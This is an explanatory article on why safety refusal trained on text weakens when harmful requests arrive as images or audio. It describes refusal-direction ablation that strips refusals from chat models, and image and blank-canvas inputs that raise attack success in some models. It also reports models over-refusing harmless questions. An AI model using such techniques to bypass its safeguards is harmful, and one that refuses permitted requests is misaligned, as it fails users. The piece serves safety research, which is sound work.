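# Why refusal learned from text often fails on images and audio: explanations from model representations and how to test them

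## How images and sound enter a language model trained to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat assistants train these models further to follow instructions and decline requests that could lead to harm. Many of the models now also accept images and recorded speech, and they often answer requests in an image or recording that they would decline as typed text. Researchers disagree about why. Their explanations concern what happens inside the model between the input and the first word of the reply, and most of their methods come from earlier work on text.

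### From the request to the first word of the reply

Suppose a user types "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house". The chat software adds a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins, and splits the result into tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at position i:

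new vector at i = old vector at i + attention (over positions 1 to i) + MLP (at position i)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position of the prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the first token of the reply.

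That first token is informative, because chat models open their refusals with a few stock phrases. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, built their measure of refusal on it. They fixed one list of refusal openers ("I'm", "Sorry", "Unfortunately") and one of compliance openers ("Sure", "Here", "Certainly"), and defined a margin G from the scores z of the tokens on each list:

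G = log Σ exp(z, refusal openers) − log Σ exp(z, compliance openers)

A higher G means a stronger lean towards refusal. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from Alibaba that accepts speech, the sign of G agreed with other models' judgements of the full replies in 81% of 180 cases, and in 97% of the cases where G was above 3 or below -3. G is a decent proxy for those judgements, but it is least reliable near zero.

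Now the user writes the same sentence on paper and sends a photograph. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. An image encoder called CLIP converts the photograph into a set of feature vectors, and a connector, here a single matrix, maps each one to a vector of the same length as a word embedding. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the next version, LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP encoder for images of 336 × 336 pixels, a two-layer connector, and the text model Vicuna 1.5, derived from Llama 2, as its backbone. The encoder divides the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which produces 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. After the connector, these enter the backbone in one sequence with the embeddings of any text the user typed. Although the image vectors have the same length as word embeddings, nothing in the architecture makes them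 resemble the embeddings of the words on the paper.

A spoken version of the request takes a similar route. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech encoder processes the recording and a connector passes the result to a 28-layer text backbone. DeSTA2.5, another of the five speech models that Foo and Lee examined, also gives its backbone an automatic transcript of the recording, so part of the spoken request reaches the backbone as ordinary text.

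The prompt ends with the same template tokens whether the request arrives as text, an image or audio, and the model starts its reply from the hidden state at the last of these tokens. Most studies that compare the channels therefore take their measurements at that token.

### Adapted and natively multimodal models

LLaVA is an adapted model, meaning its developers attached an encoder to a finished text model. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes its two training stages. In the first, the developers train only the connector, using captioned images. In the second, they train the connector and the backbone together on instructions and answers about images. The second stage changes the weights that produce the text model's refusals, but it is optional, and DeSTA2.5 keeps its backbone frozen.

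A natively multimodal model learns from several modalities from early in its training, rather than starting from a finished text model already trained to refuse. The usual labels don't reliably distinguish these two designs, because papers define them differently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) classifies LLaVA as "late fusion", whereas *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies it as "early fusion" and reserves "native fusion" for models trained end to end from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) instead uses early and late fusion to describe where image and text meet in the network. In its comparison, early fusion did better at equal total size, though the gap narrowed as the text model grew.

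### Safety fine-tuning

Developers teach refusal mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce written refusals to harmful requests. In preference training, they collect alternative replies to the same request, with a judgement of which is better, and train the model to favour the better kind, which for a harmful request is normally the refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists the Qwen and Yi chat models it studies under fine-tuning, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 under preference training.

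Both methods need examples, and these have mostly been text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) explain that unsafe multimodal data is much harder to collect than unsafe text, so multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the backbone and receive little safety training of their own. They present this as a premise, not a finding. An adapted model's backbone has usually gone through safety fine-tuning before anyone attaches an encoder, which also suggests that the examples were mostly text. Test material tends to start as text too. Foo and Lee produced their 588 harmful recordings by running prompts from three text benchmarks through a speech synthesiser.

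### Finding a direction for refusal

A hidden state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the hidden states of many prompts form a cloud. The simplest description of how two clouds differ is the vector from the centre of one to the centre of the other. For refusal, a researcher picks a layer and a token position and computes

r = mean(hidden states of refused prompts) − mean(hidden states of answered prompts)

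This vector is the refusal direction. The example below shows how it works in two dimensions, using four invented prompts and their invented hidden states.

| Prompt | Model's reply | Hidden state | Coordinate along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to break into a house | refuses | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| How to forge a prescription | refuses | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| How to paint a front door | answers | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
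| How to choose a plumber | answers | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The refused prompts have mean (5, 6) and the answered ones (2, 2), so the difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The last column lists each state's coordinate along u, which is the dot product of the two. For the first row, this is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8.0. We also assume that this toy model refuses whenever the coordinate exceeds 5.3, the midpoint between the two group averages.

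A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) presents a linear probe alongside the difference of means. Training a linear probe fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the sign of w·x + b matches the refusal labels. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5.3, the probe classifies all four prompts correctly. A probe that uses only the second number, with a threshold of 4, also classifies them correctly, even though the toy model does not use that rule. A probe can therefore show that the hidden state contains some information, but not whether the model uses it.

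For that the researcher has to change the state and watch the reply. Ablation removes the component along the direction:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

Ablating the component along r from the burglary prompt's state gives (4, 7) − 8.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinate along r is now zero, and the model answers. Ablation therefore tests whether refusal depends on the component. Steering, which adds r to a state, tests whether the component is enough to cause refusal. For the painting prompt, steering gives (1, 3) + (3, 4) = (4, 7), the same state as the burglary prompt, and the model refuses to explain how to paint a door.

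D'Incà and colleagues use a different steering rule, x′ = x + α(x·u)u, which amplifies the state's existing component along u. With α = 1, the coordinate of the painting prompt doubles from 3.0 to 6.0, so this harmless prompt also crosses the boundary. The effect of this rule depends on where zero lies along u, so anything that shifts all states of one kind along u also changes how steering moves them.

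Patching copies all or part of a state from one run of the model into another. Suppose the photographed burglary request produces the state (3, 2), whose coordinate along u is 3.4, and the model answers it. The researcher replaces this state with (4, 7) from the typed run, and the model refuses. The difference between the two runs at this layer and position is therefore enough to account for the different replies. A narrower patch copies only the typed run's coordinate, 8.0, by adding 4.6u to (3, 2), which gives (5.76, 5.68). If that alone restores refusal, the relevant difference lies along u.

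In real models, the probe and the interventions can give very different results. Foo and Lee projected the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Omni onto a direction fitted to harmful and benign speech. At every backbone layer they tested, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one at least 99.7% of the time. But ablating the direction lowered the refusal margin G by only 0.10 at layer 8, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. When they ablated at layer 16 and then added back each prompt's original coordinate, a restricted form of patching, they recovered 95% of the lost margin.

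The size of the layer-16 effect is partly due to the prompts. The benign prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with natural benign prompts, the drop shrank to 1.79, still far more than the 0.03 at layer 8. A small effect at one layer may also understate that layer's role, because later layers may repair what the ablation removes. Ablating the directions of layers 8 to 15 together lowered G by 6.01, although layer 15 has a large effect by itself and could account for much of that drop.

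### The study behind the method

Arditi and colleagues applied differences of means to refusal after other researchers had used them for concepts such as truth and sentiment. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using only text input. For each model, they computed a candidate vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template position after the instruction. They kept the candidate whose ablation best suppressed refusal on 32 other harmful instructions, provided that adding it induced refusal and ablating it barely changed behaviour on harmless prompts. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because ablating one might simply block the words "I cannot".

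Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and position reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer caused refusals in a test of 100 harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then built the ablation permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and ran the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attack success rate, the share of requests that got a harmful answer, rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, and reached 79.9% without it. General ability barely suffered. In the largest model of each family, the score on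 MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models.

This is strong evidence that a single component controls refusal of typed requests in these models, but it is less clear what the component represents. The harmful prompts in the study were also the ones the models refused, so the averaging cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Later studies find separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

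A model also has more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, but at the strengths reported in detail, the models mostly refused nearly everything, including harmless prompts, so differences between the directions would have been hard to see. Ablation gave clearer evidence of a difference, because after Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests they had other reasons to decline,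 such as incomplete ones. The vector r therefore depends on which refused prompts go into the average, and two studies that each report "the refusal direction" of a model may have measured different things.

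## What counts as a safety gap between modalities

A modality safety gap is the difference in refusal between text and non-text inputs that carry the same harmful request and that the model understands equally well. For images, this means:

gap = refusal rate for typed requests − refusal rate for the same requests sent as images

Both rates cover only the requests the model understands in both forms. A positive gap means the model refuses less often when the request arrives as an image than as text.

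The condition about understanding matters because the argument that refusal should carry over from text to images assumes, as Premise 1, that the model takes in the content that makes the input harmful. If a model can't tell that a photograph shows a burglar forcing a door, it has no reason to refuse. A harmless answer then reflects weak image recognition, and better safety training would not change it.

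### Five combinations of text and image

Researchers studying multimodal safety test several kinds of input, and a result for one kind does not necessarily apply to another. The table below shows five kinds of input, using the burglary request as an example.

| Combination | Typed text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, irrelevant image | "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house" | A beach |
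| Harmful text, related image | "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house" | The neighbour's front door |
| Innocuous text, harmful image | "List the steps for doing this" | A burglar forcing a door |
| Rendered text | "Answer the question in the image" | The burglary request, written out in words |
| Harmless question, harmful image | "What time of day is it here?" | A burglar forcing a door |

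When the typed text explicitly states the harmful request, the model could refuse it without using the image. Any change in refusal when an image is attached then measures the image's effect on a decision that the text should already settle. This effect is useful to know, but the request is still made in text.

The harmful part of the request moves from text to image when the text is innocuous and the image contains the harmful content, either as a scene or as rendered text. Only these implicitly harmful inputs can reveal a safety gap in the strict sense. Rendered text allows the closest comparison with typed text because the words are the same.

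A model should answer a harmless question about a harmful image, because a good answer does no damage. Refusing such a question, such as what time of day it is in a photograph of a burglary, is called over-refusal. A low refusal rate on these questions is therefore not a sign of a safety gap, although the test can show whether harmful content in an image triggers refusal by itself.

### What can distort the comparison

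To move the harm from the text into an image, a researcher usually has to rewrite the text. For example, "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house" becomes "List the steps for doing this" with a photograph. The vaguer wording might make the model less likely to refuse even without an image. A good control replaces the photograph with a typed description, such as "A man is forcing a front door with a crowbar. List the steps for doing this." If the model also answers this version, its failure to refuse doesn't depend on the image.

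Some harms are also hard to show in an image. A photograph can show a burglary but can hardly show a request to defame a colleague or hide income from the tax office, so the image version of such a request conveys less than the typed one. Even for physical acts, suitable images are scarce. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected harmful images for vision-language models (VLMs), which accept both images and text. The images needed to make sense with an instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. Of 21,211 candidates, only 2,417 passed a filter that required each image to be clearly harmful and to show an activity with steps.

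A researcher can test whether the model understands each item by asking it, in a separate run, to describe the picture or copy out the words, and can then drop the items it gets wrong. But a model that correctly names a weapon when asked what is in the picture may still not use that information when asked for a list of steps.

The way a study counts refusals can also create or hide a gap. Keyword scoring counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". It misses refusals worded differently and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then answer. After one of Li and colleagues' interventions on the internals of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the refusal rate fell by 23.5 points under keyword scoring but by only 2 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the full replies. The intervention had mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals. An image could have a similar effect,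 for example by leading the model to open with a comment on the picture.

### Splitting a refusal rate into steps

Suppose we send a model 100 harmful requests, each once as typed text and once as a picture. We record whether it refuses, and in separate runs we ask it to describe each input and to say whether the content is harmful. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity we assume this model refuses only requests it has understood and judged harmful.

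| | Typed, all 100 requests | Pictures, all 100 requests | Typed, only the 60 requests understood as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in the content | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Judges it harmful | 95 | 48 | 58 |
| Refuses | 90 | 36 | 57 |

The raw refusal rates are 90% for typed requests and 36% for pictures, a difference of 54 points. But the model understood only 60 of the pictures. It refused 57 of those 60 requests when they were typed and 36 when they were shown as pictures, so the gap is 95% − 60% = 35 points. Comparing the 60% with the 90% for all typed requests would give 30 points, which is too low because, in this example, the model refuses typed requests more often when they are ones that pictures convey well.

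We can also trace each of the 54 lost refusals to a step:

- 33 (90 − 57) belong to requests that the model did not understand as pictures, so premise 1 fails for them.
- 10 (58 − 48) belong to requests that it understood in both forms but judged harmful less often as pictures.
- 11 arise at the last step, because the model answered 12 of the pictures that it had judged harmful but only 1 of the corresponding typed requests.

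The same raw difference could have come entirely from the first of these sources, in which case there would be no safety gap, or entirely from the last, in which case better image recognition would not help. We cannot tell which from a study that reports only 90% and 36%.

### Ten models under the same conditions

Li and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of these input types. They tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, six adapted and four released as natively multimodal. They drew harmful requests from HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench, which pairs requests with images. They kept the 472 requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when they were written as plain text.

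Each request appeared under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture related to the request, and the request rendered as text in three styles. The typed text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction that said the image showed an activity and asked for detailed steps to perform it. These 24 combinations produced about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or compliance.

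The table gives refusal rates in percent for the conditions closest to the five combinations above, with plain typed requests for comparison.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, ordinary photo | Harmful text, related picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, rendered request | Harmless question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 |
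| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 17.5 |
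| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

When the typed text stated the harmful request, most models refused it regardless of the image. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time under all eight conditions, and an ordinary photograph raised refusal in seven models. But a related harmful picture lowered refusal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases where the model switched to answering, it referred to the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused least often with no image, and adding any image, even a blank one, raised its refusal rate to between 88% and 99%.

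The choice of requests partly explains this stability. Li and colleagues kept only requests that nearly every model refused as text, so adding an image could raise the refusal rate very little. Their filter also removed many of the requests that a model only just refuses or only just answers, where an image would be most likely to change the model's decision.

Refusal rates varied much more under the neutral instruction. Models refused harmful pictures 10 to 93% of the time and rendered text 62 to 100% of the time. Compared with the same model's rate for typed requests, the rate for pictures was 5 to 69 points lower, while the rate for rendered text ranged from 18 points lower to 5 points higher. Whether a model was adapted or natively multimodal does not predict the result, since the highest and lowest rates for pictures both came from models released as natively multimodal. Qwen3.5-9B and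 its "thinking" variant refused typed requests about equally often, but they refused harmful pictures 93.4% and 50.8% of the time, respectively.

Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on the words a model can read in the image, and they support this with an analysis of individual neurons. The difference may also arise because a picture of a scene can leave unclear what the user wants, whereas a written request states it exactly. Li and colleagues report no test of whether each model understood each picture, so failures of premise 1 may account for an unknown part of the 5 to 69 points. Premise 1 seems safer for rendered text, because Qwen3.5-9B refused every rendered request under the neutral instruction, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without reading them. A baseline for harmless images would strengthen this inference, but Li and colleagues give neutral-instruction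 results only for harmful pictures and rendered text.

Scoring every reply as either refusal or compliance also adds some uncertainty. If a model mistakes the burglar for a locksmith and lists harmless steps, its reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Under its instructions, GPT-4o was to count a reply as compliance only if it contained substantive harmful content, and to count generic non-answers as refusals. A misunderstood picture could have raised or lowered the measured refusal rate, depending on how GPT-4o scored such replies.

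The ten models also refused 4 to 42% of harmless questions when these were paired with harmful pictures, compared with 1 to 6% of the same questions without an image. In several models, ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect, so the increase there can't be due mainly to the harmful content. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 37.1% of harmless questions paired with an ordinary photograph, and Gemma 4 31B refused 19.2%, slightly more than it did with harmful pictures. Harmful content made the clearest difference in Qwen3-VL-32B, where refusal rose from 8.8% with ordinary photographs to 24.8% with harmful ones.

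Rendered text provides a cleaner test of harmless questions, because a researcher can change a few words and leave the rest of the image alone. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to "Describe the image" when the image contained a written harmful instruction. Refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. After Ren and colleagues replaced the harmful terms with harmless ones, GPT-4.1 refused only 0.6% of the images, so it must have read the words and reacted to them. GPT-5 may have read them too, since a model can describe a harmful instruction without following it. Ren and colleagues think the best reply describes the image and warns about its content, but even the best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this only 12.9% of the time.

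### What a blank image does

In most of these comparisons, a model's behaviour may depend on how well it understands the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility in *The Uncontrolled Variable* by sending the full text of each request twice, once alone and once with a blank white canvas. They used the same canvas file for every request in a condition, so it carried no information about any of them.

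They tested four hosted models, accessed through a company's servers, and seven open-weight models that they ran themselves. Their main test used 100 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but are not. They also measured attack success on harmful requests. GPT-5-mini judged the replies. The table shows the change in percent from text alone to text with the canvas, for all but one of the models.

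| Model | Refusal of borderline harmless requests | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
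| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

The canvas made three of the hosted models and Qwen3-VL-8B much stricter, but did not make them refuse everything. On 100 plainly neutral instructions, it changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points in three of the four hosted models and raised it from 1% to 14% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The canvas thus acted mainly on requests near the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers. It also prevented some harmful answers, but the only large reduction was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reduction in GPT-4o mini was a difference of only five replies.

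The first sample of borderline requests covered only two of OR-Bench's ten topics, deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 300 requests spread evenly across all ten. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 23 to 35 points. The increases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52 points) and GPT-4o mini (36 points) were only slightly larger than before.

Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, gave many more harmful answers with the canvas. In LLaVA-1.5, 39 verdicts changed, all from safe to harmful. Some of these changes may involve lost warnings more than lost refusals. In a phishing example from Zhang and colleagues, the reply to text alone called the act illegal and unethical before answering, while the reply with the canvas opened with "Here is a detailed guide". Attack success and refusal are separate measures, and a canvas can change one more than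 the other.

Zhang and colleagues then tested several ordinary explanations for the stricter behaviour. One was that an image adds tokens, and a model might refuse more when its input is longer. Qwen3-VL-8B converts larger canvases into more tokens, from 64 for the smallest they used to 2,304 for the largest. When they padded the typed requests with neutral filler to about the same lengths, the model refused 47, 50 and 54% of them, never more than the 54% it refused without padding. With canvases that produced similar numbers of tokens, it refused 73, 76 and 86%, so input length does not explain the effect in this model.

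A company might also want its model to be more careful whenever a user attaches an image, perhaps because sensitive requests often come with one, but such a policy should not depend on the colour of a blank canvas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 28 points higher with an image containing a caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same size. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate, by contrast, stayed within an 8-point range across all the colours, sizes and contents that Zhang and colleagues tried.

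Hosted models may have extra safety filters, and the canvas could be triggering them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B, the model missing from the table, both through Amazon's Bedrock service and on their own servers. The refusal rates differed by at most 3 points, and the canvas raised refusal by 7 points in both setups. This is weak evidence against the filter explanation, because the canvas has only a small effect on Gemma 3. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves without a filter, the canvas raised refusal by 32, 28 and 29 points in three runs. They chose this model because it showed the largest effect of five, so the results show that the effect can occur without a filter but not how common that is.

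Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the image was a placeholder only reduced the increase in refusal from 54 to 42 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the canvas alone had no clear effect, but the canvas and the instruction together raised refusal from 15% to 47%. Even with nothing attached, a system message telling Gemini to respond to the text raised refusal from 14% to 24%, and adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised it to 40%. Some of the apparent effect of images can therefore come from text that mentions an attachment. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the canvas still added 20 points when the system message mentioned an image in both conditions.

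The direction of the effect may also depend on how the user writes the request. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 harmful requests in four forms, including plain wording, set theory and computer code. Adding the canvas lowered attack success in three of the forms, with clear drops of 10 and 12 points in two of them. In the code form, attack success rose by 10 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Ten replies to the plain requests changed. Without the canvas, all ten began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content, whereas with the canvas the model only refused.

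Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and their results for it are consistent. Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image barely changed how often the model refused clearly harmful requests (97.0% to 98.5%) or unrelated harmless questions (2.0% to 5.3%). For borderline requests, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise in refusals from 54% to 82%. A benchmark made up of clear cases can therefore miss most of an image's effect on refusal.

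Explanations of the gap therefore have to account for differences in direction as well as size. The same blank canvas makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 stricter and Pixtral-12B more permissive. In Gemma 4 31B, refusal under the neutral instruction was 5 points higher for rendered text than for typed requests and 5 points lower for harmful pictures. The claim that images always weaken refusal may fit some models well, but it conflicts with much of this evidence.

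### Image tests in developers' system cards

Developers publish some image results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of safe replies to disallowed requests that combine text and images. In OpenAI's tests, Astra, released in September 2026, generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower in the hate category, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes a similar image test.

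Older models already scored high on this kind of test. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that compiles benchmark results, lists scores of 94.6 to 99.5 for GPT-4o across six categories of harm and 96.8 to 100 for the thinking version of GPT-5. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives harmless replies to single-turn harmful requests at a high rate, but that overall result does not separate images from text.

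OpenAI's results suggest that its recent models usually reply safely when harmful text and images arrive together, but these results do not measure the modality safety gap. The typed part of a combined request may be harmful enough to trigger refusal without the image. A safe reply is also not always a refusal, and a model that misreads the image and answers harmlessly would presumably get full credit. Measuring the gap in Astra would require refusal rates for the same requests as typed text and as images, and a check that the model understood both.

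## The argument that refusal should carry over, and whether images are encoded like text

Suppose a model refuses the typed request "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house". We can argue that it should also refuse a photograph of the same words. The argument has six premises:

1. The model takes in the content that makes the input harmful.
2. That content reaches the layers that decide on refusal in the form text gives it.
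3. Multimodal training left the learned refusal intact.
4. The image tokens do not otherwise move the model's state relative to the refusal boundary.
5. Recognised harm leads to refusal, as it does for text.
6. The learned refusal responds to harm, not to wording.

If the premises are true, the model should refuse the photograph as it refused the typed request. It refused that request because the request was harmful (premise 6), so the absence of typed words in the photograph makes no difference. The model takes in the same harmful content from the photograph (premise 1), and the layers that determine refusal receive it in the same form (premise 2). Those layers still work as they did before the model learned to accept images (premise 3). Nothing else about the photograph makes the model less likely to refuse (premise 4), and recognising the harm is enough to make it refuse (premise 5). If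 the model answers the photograph, at least one premise is therefore false.

| False premise | Explanation | What happens to the photographed request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure to understand the image | The model can't read the handwriting |
| 2 | Encoding account | The model reads the request, but the harm arrives in a form the refusal layers don't pick up |
| 3 | Erosion account | Training on images has weakened refusal, which should also show on typed requests |
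| 4 | Displacement account | Any image, even a blank one, moves the state away from refusal |
| 5 | Recognition-without-refusal account | The model registers the harm and answers anyway |
| 6 | Wording account | Refusal depends on words such as "break into", so the model may refuse the handwriting but answer a picture of a burglary |

A failure of premise 1 doesn't count as a safety gap. The other five accounts are compatible, and different ones may be true of different models.

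Premises 2 and 4 are easy to confuse, since both concern where image states lie compared with text states. It helps to split the hidden state for an image into two parts:

h(image) = s + c(image)

Here s is a shift that every image causes, and c is the part that depends on what the image shows. Premise 4 is about s and premise 2 is about c. In the toy model from earlier, which refuses when the coordinate along the refusal direction exceeds 5.3, the typed burglary request scored 8.0 and the typed painting request 3.0. Suppose photographs of these requests score 5.0 and 0.0. The model answers both, but the harmful request still scores 5 points more than the harmless one, so the content still affects the coordinate and the failure to refuse comes from a shift of −3. Suppose instead that both photographs score 3.0. The harmful content no longer affects the coordinate, so premise 2 has failed,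 or premise 5 if the model represents the harm in some other part of its state.

A large distance between image states and text states therefore does not refute premise 2. We need to know whether the states for harmful and harmless images differ in the same way as the states for harmful and harmless sentences.

### The modality gap in CLIP

Many vision-language models get their image vectors from CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on images with captions. Both produce vectors of length 1, and for a batch of N pairs the training rewards a high cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, relative to the other captions. The loss for image i is

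loss = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

where x is an image vector, y a caption vector and τ a "temperature" that ended up at 1/100 in CLIP. A matching loss runs from captions to images.

One might expect this training to put an image and its caption in nearly the same place, but it doesn't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors occupy completely separate regions. They named this the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the two centres:

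Δ = mean(x) − mean(y)

On 5,000 captioned photographs, Δ had a length of 0.82. For comparison, two vectors of length 1 at a right angle are 1.41 apart.

Part of the gap exists before any training. A neural network with random weights tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A different random start gives a different cone, so the outputs of two encoders start apart. Liang and colleagues tested whether training would close the gap. They trained one CLIP model from an ordinary start, with a gap of 1.19, and another after rotating the text vectors to reduce the gap to 0.04. After training, the gaps were 1.30 and 0.75, so the loss opens a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

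Researchers agree that the modality gap exists but disagree about its cause. Liang and colleagues point to the low temperature together with mismatched pairs in the data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation in which a gap appeared even without the proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other suggested causes, including insufficient training and an information bias in the training data. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP-style encoders still often show the gap.

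A gap of this kind barely interferes with what CLIP is for, which is finding the best caption for an image. If we move every caption vector by the same amount d, the similarity between an image and caption j becomes

x·(yⱼ + d) = x·yⱼ + x·d

The last term is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change which caption scores highest (ignoring the small effect of rescaling the vectors to length 1). Narrowing the gap doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on one set of everyday photographs by widening the gap (from 90.1% to 90.8%) and on satellite images by narrowing it (from 54.1% to 56.5%). They doubt that having no gap is desirable.

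Unlike caption matching, refusal depends on a boundary learned from text. A constant shift would not change which caption fits best, but it can move a state across that boundary. Because a constant shift is s, not c, the modality gap in CLIP gives us a reason to question premise 4 but little evidence about premise 2.

The gap is also between CLIP's two encoders, and a model such as LLaVA uses only the image encoder. The connector could remove the gap, but in practice it leaves a large one. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a version of LLaVA-1.5, distances between image vectors and word vectors at the backbone's input were more than 30 times those between word vectors. Some of this difference may arise only because the image vectors are longer, which matters less because backbones typically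 rescale their vectors before each attention and MLP step.

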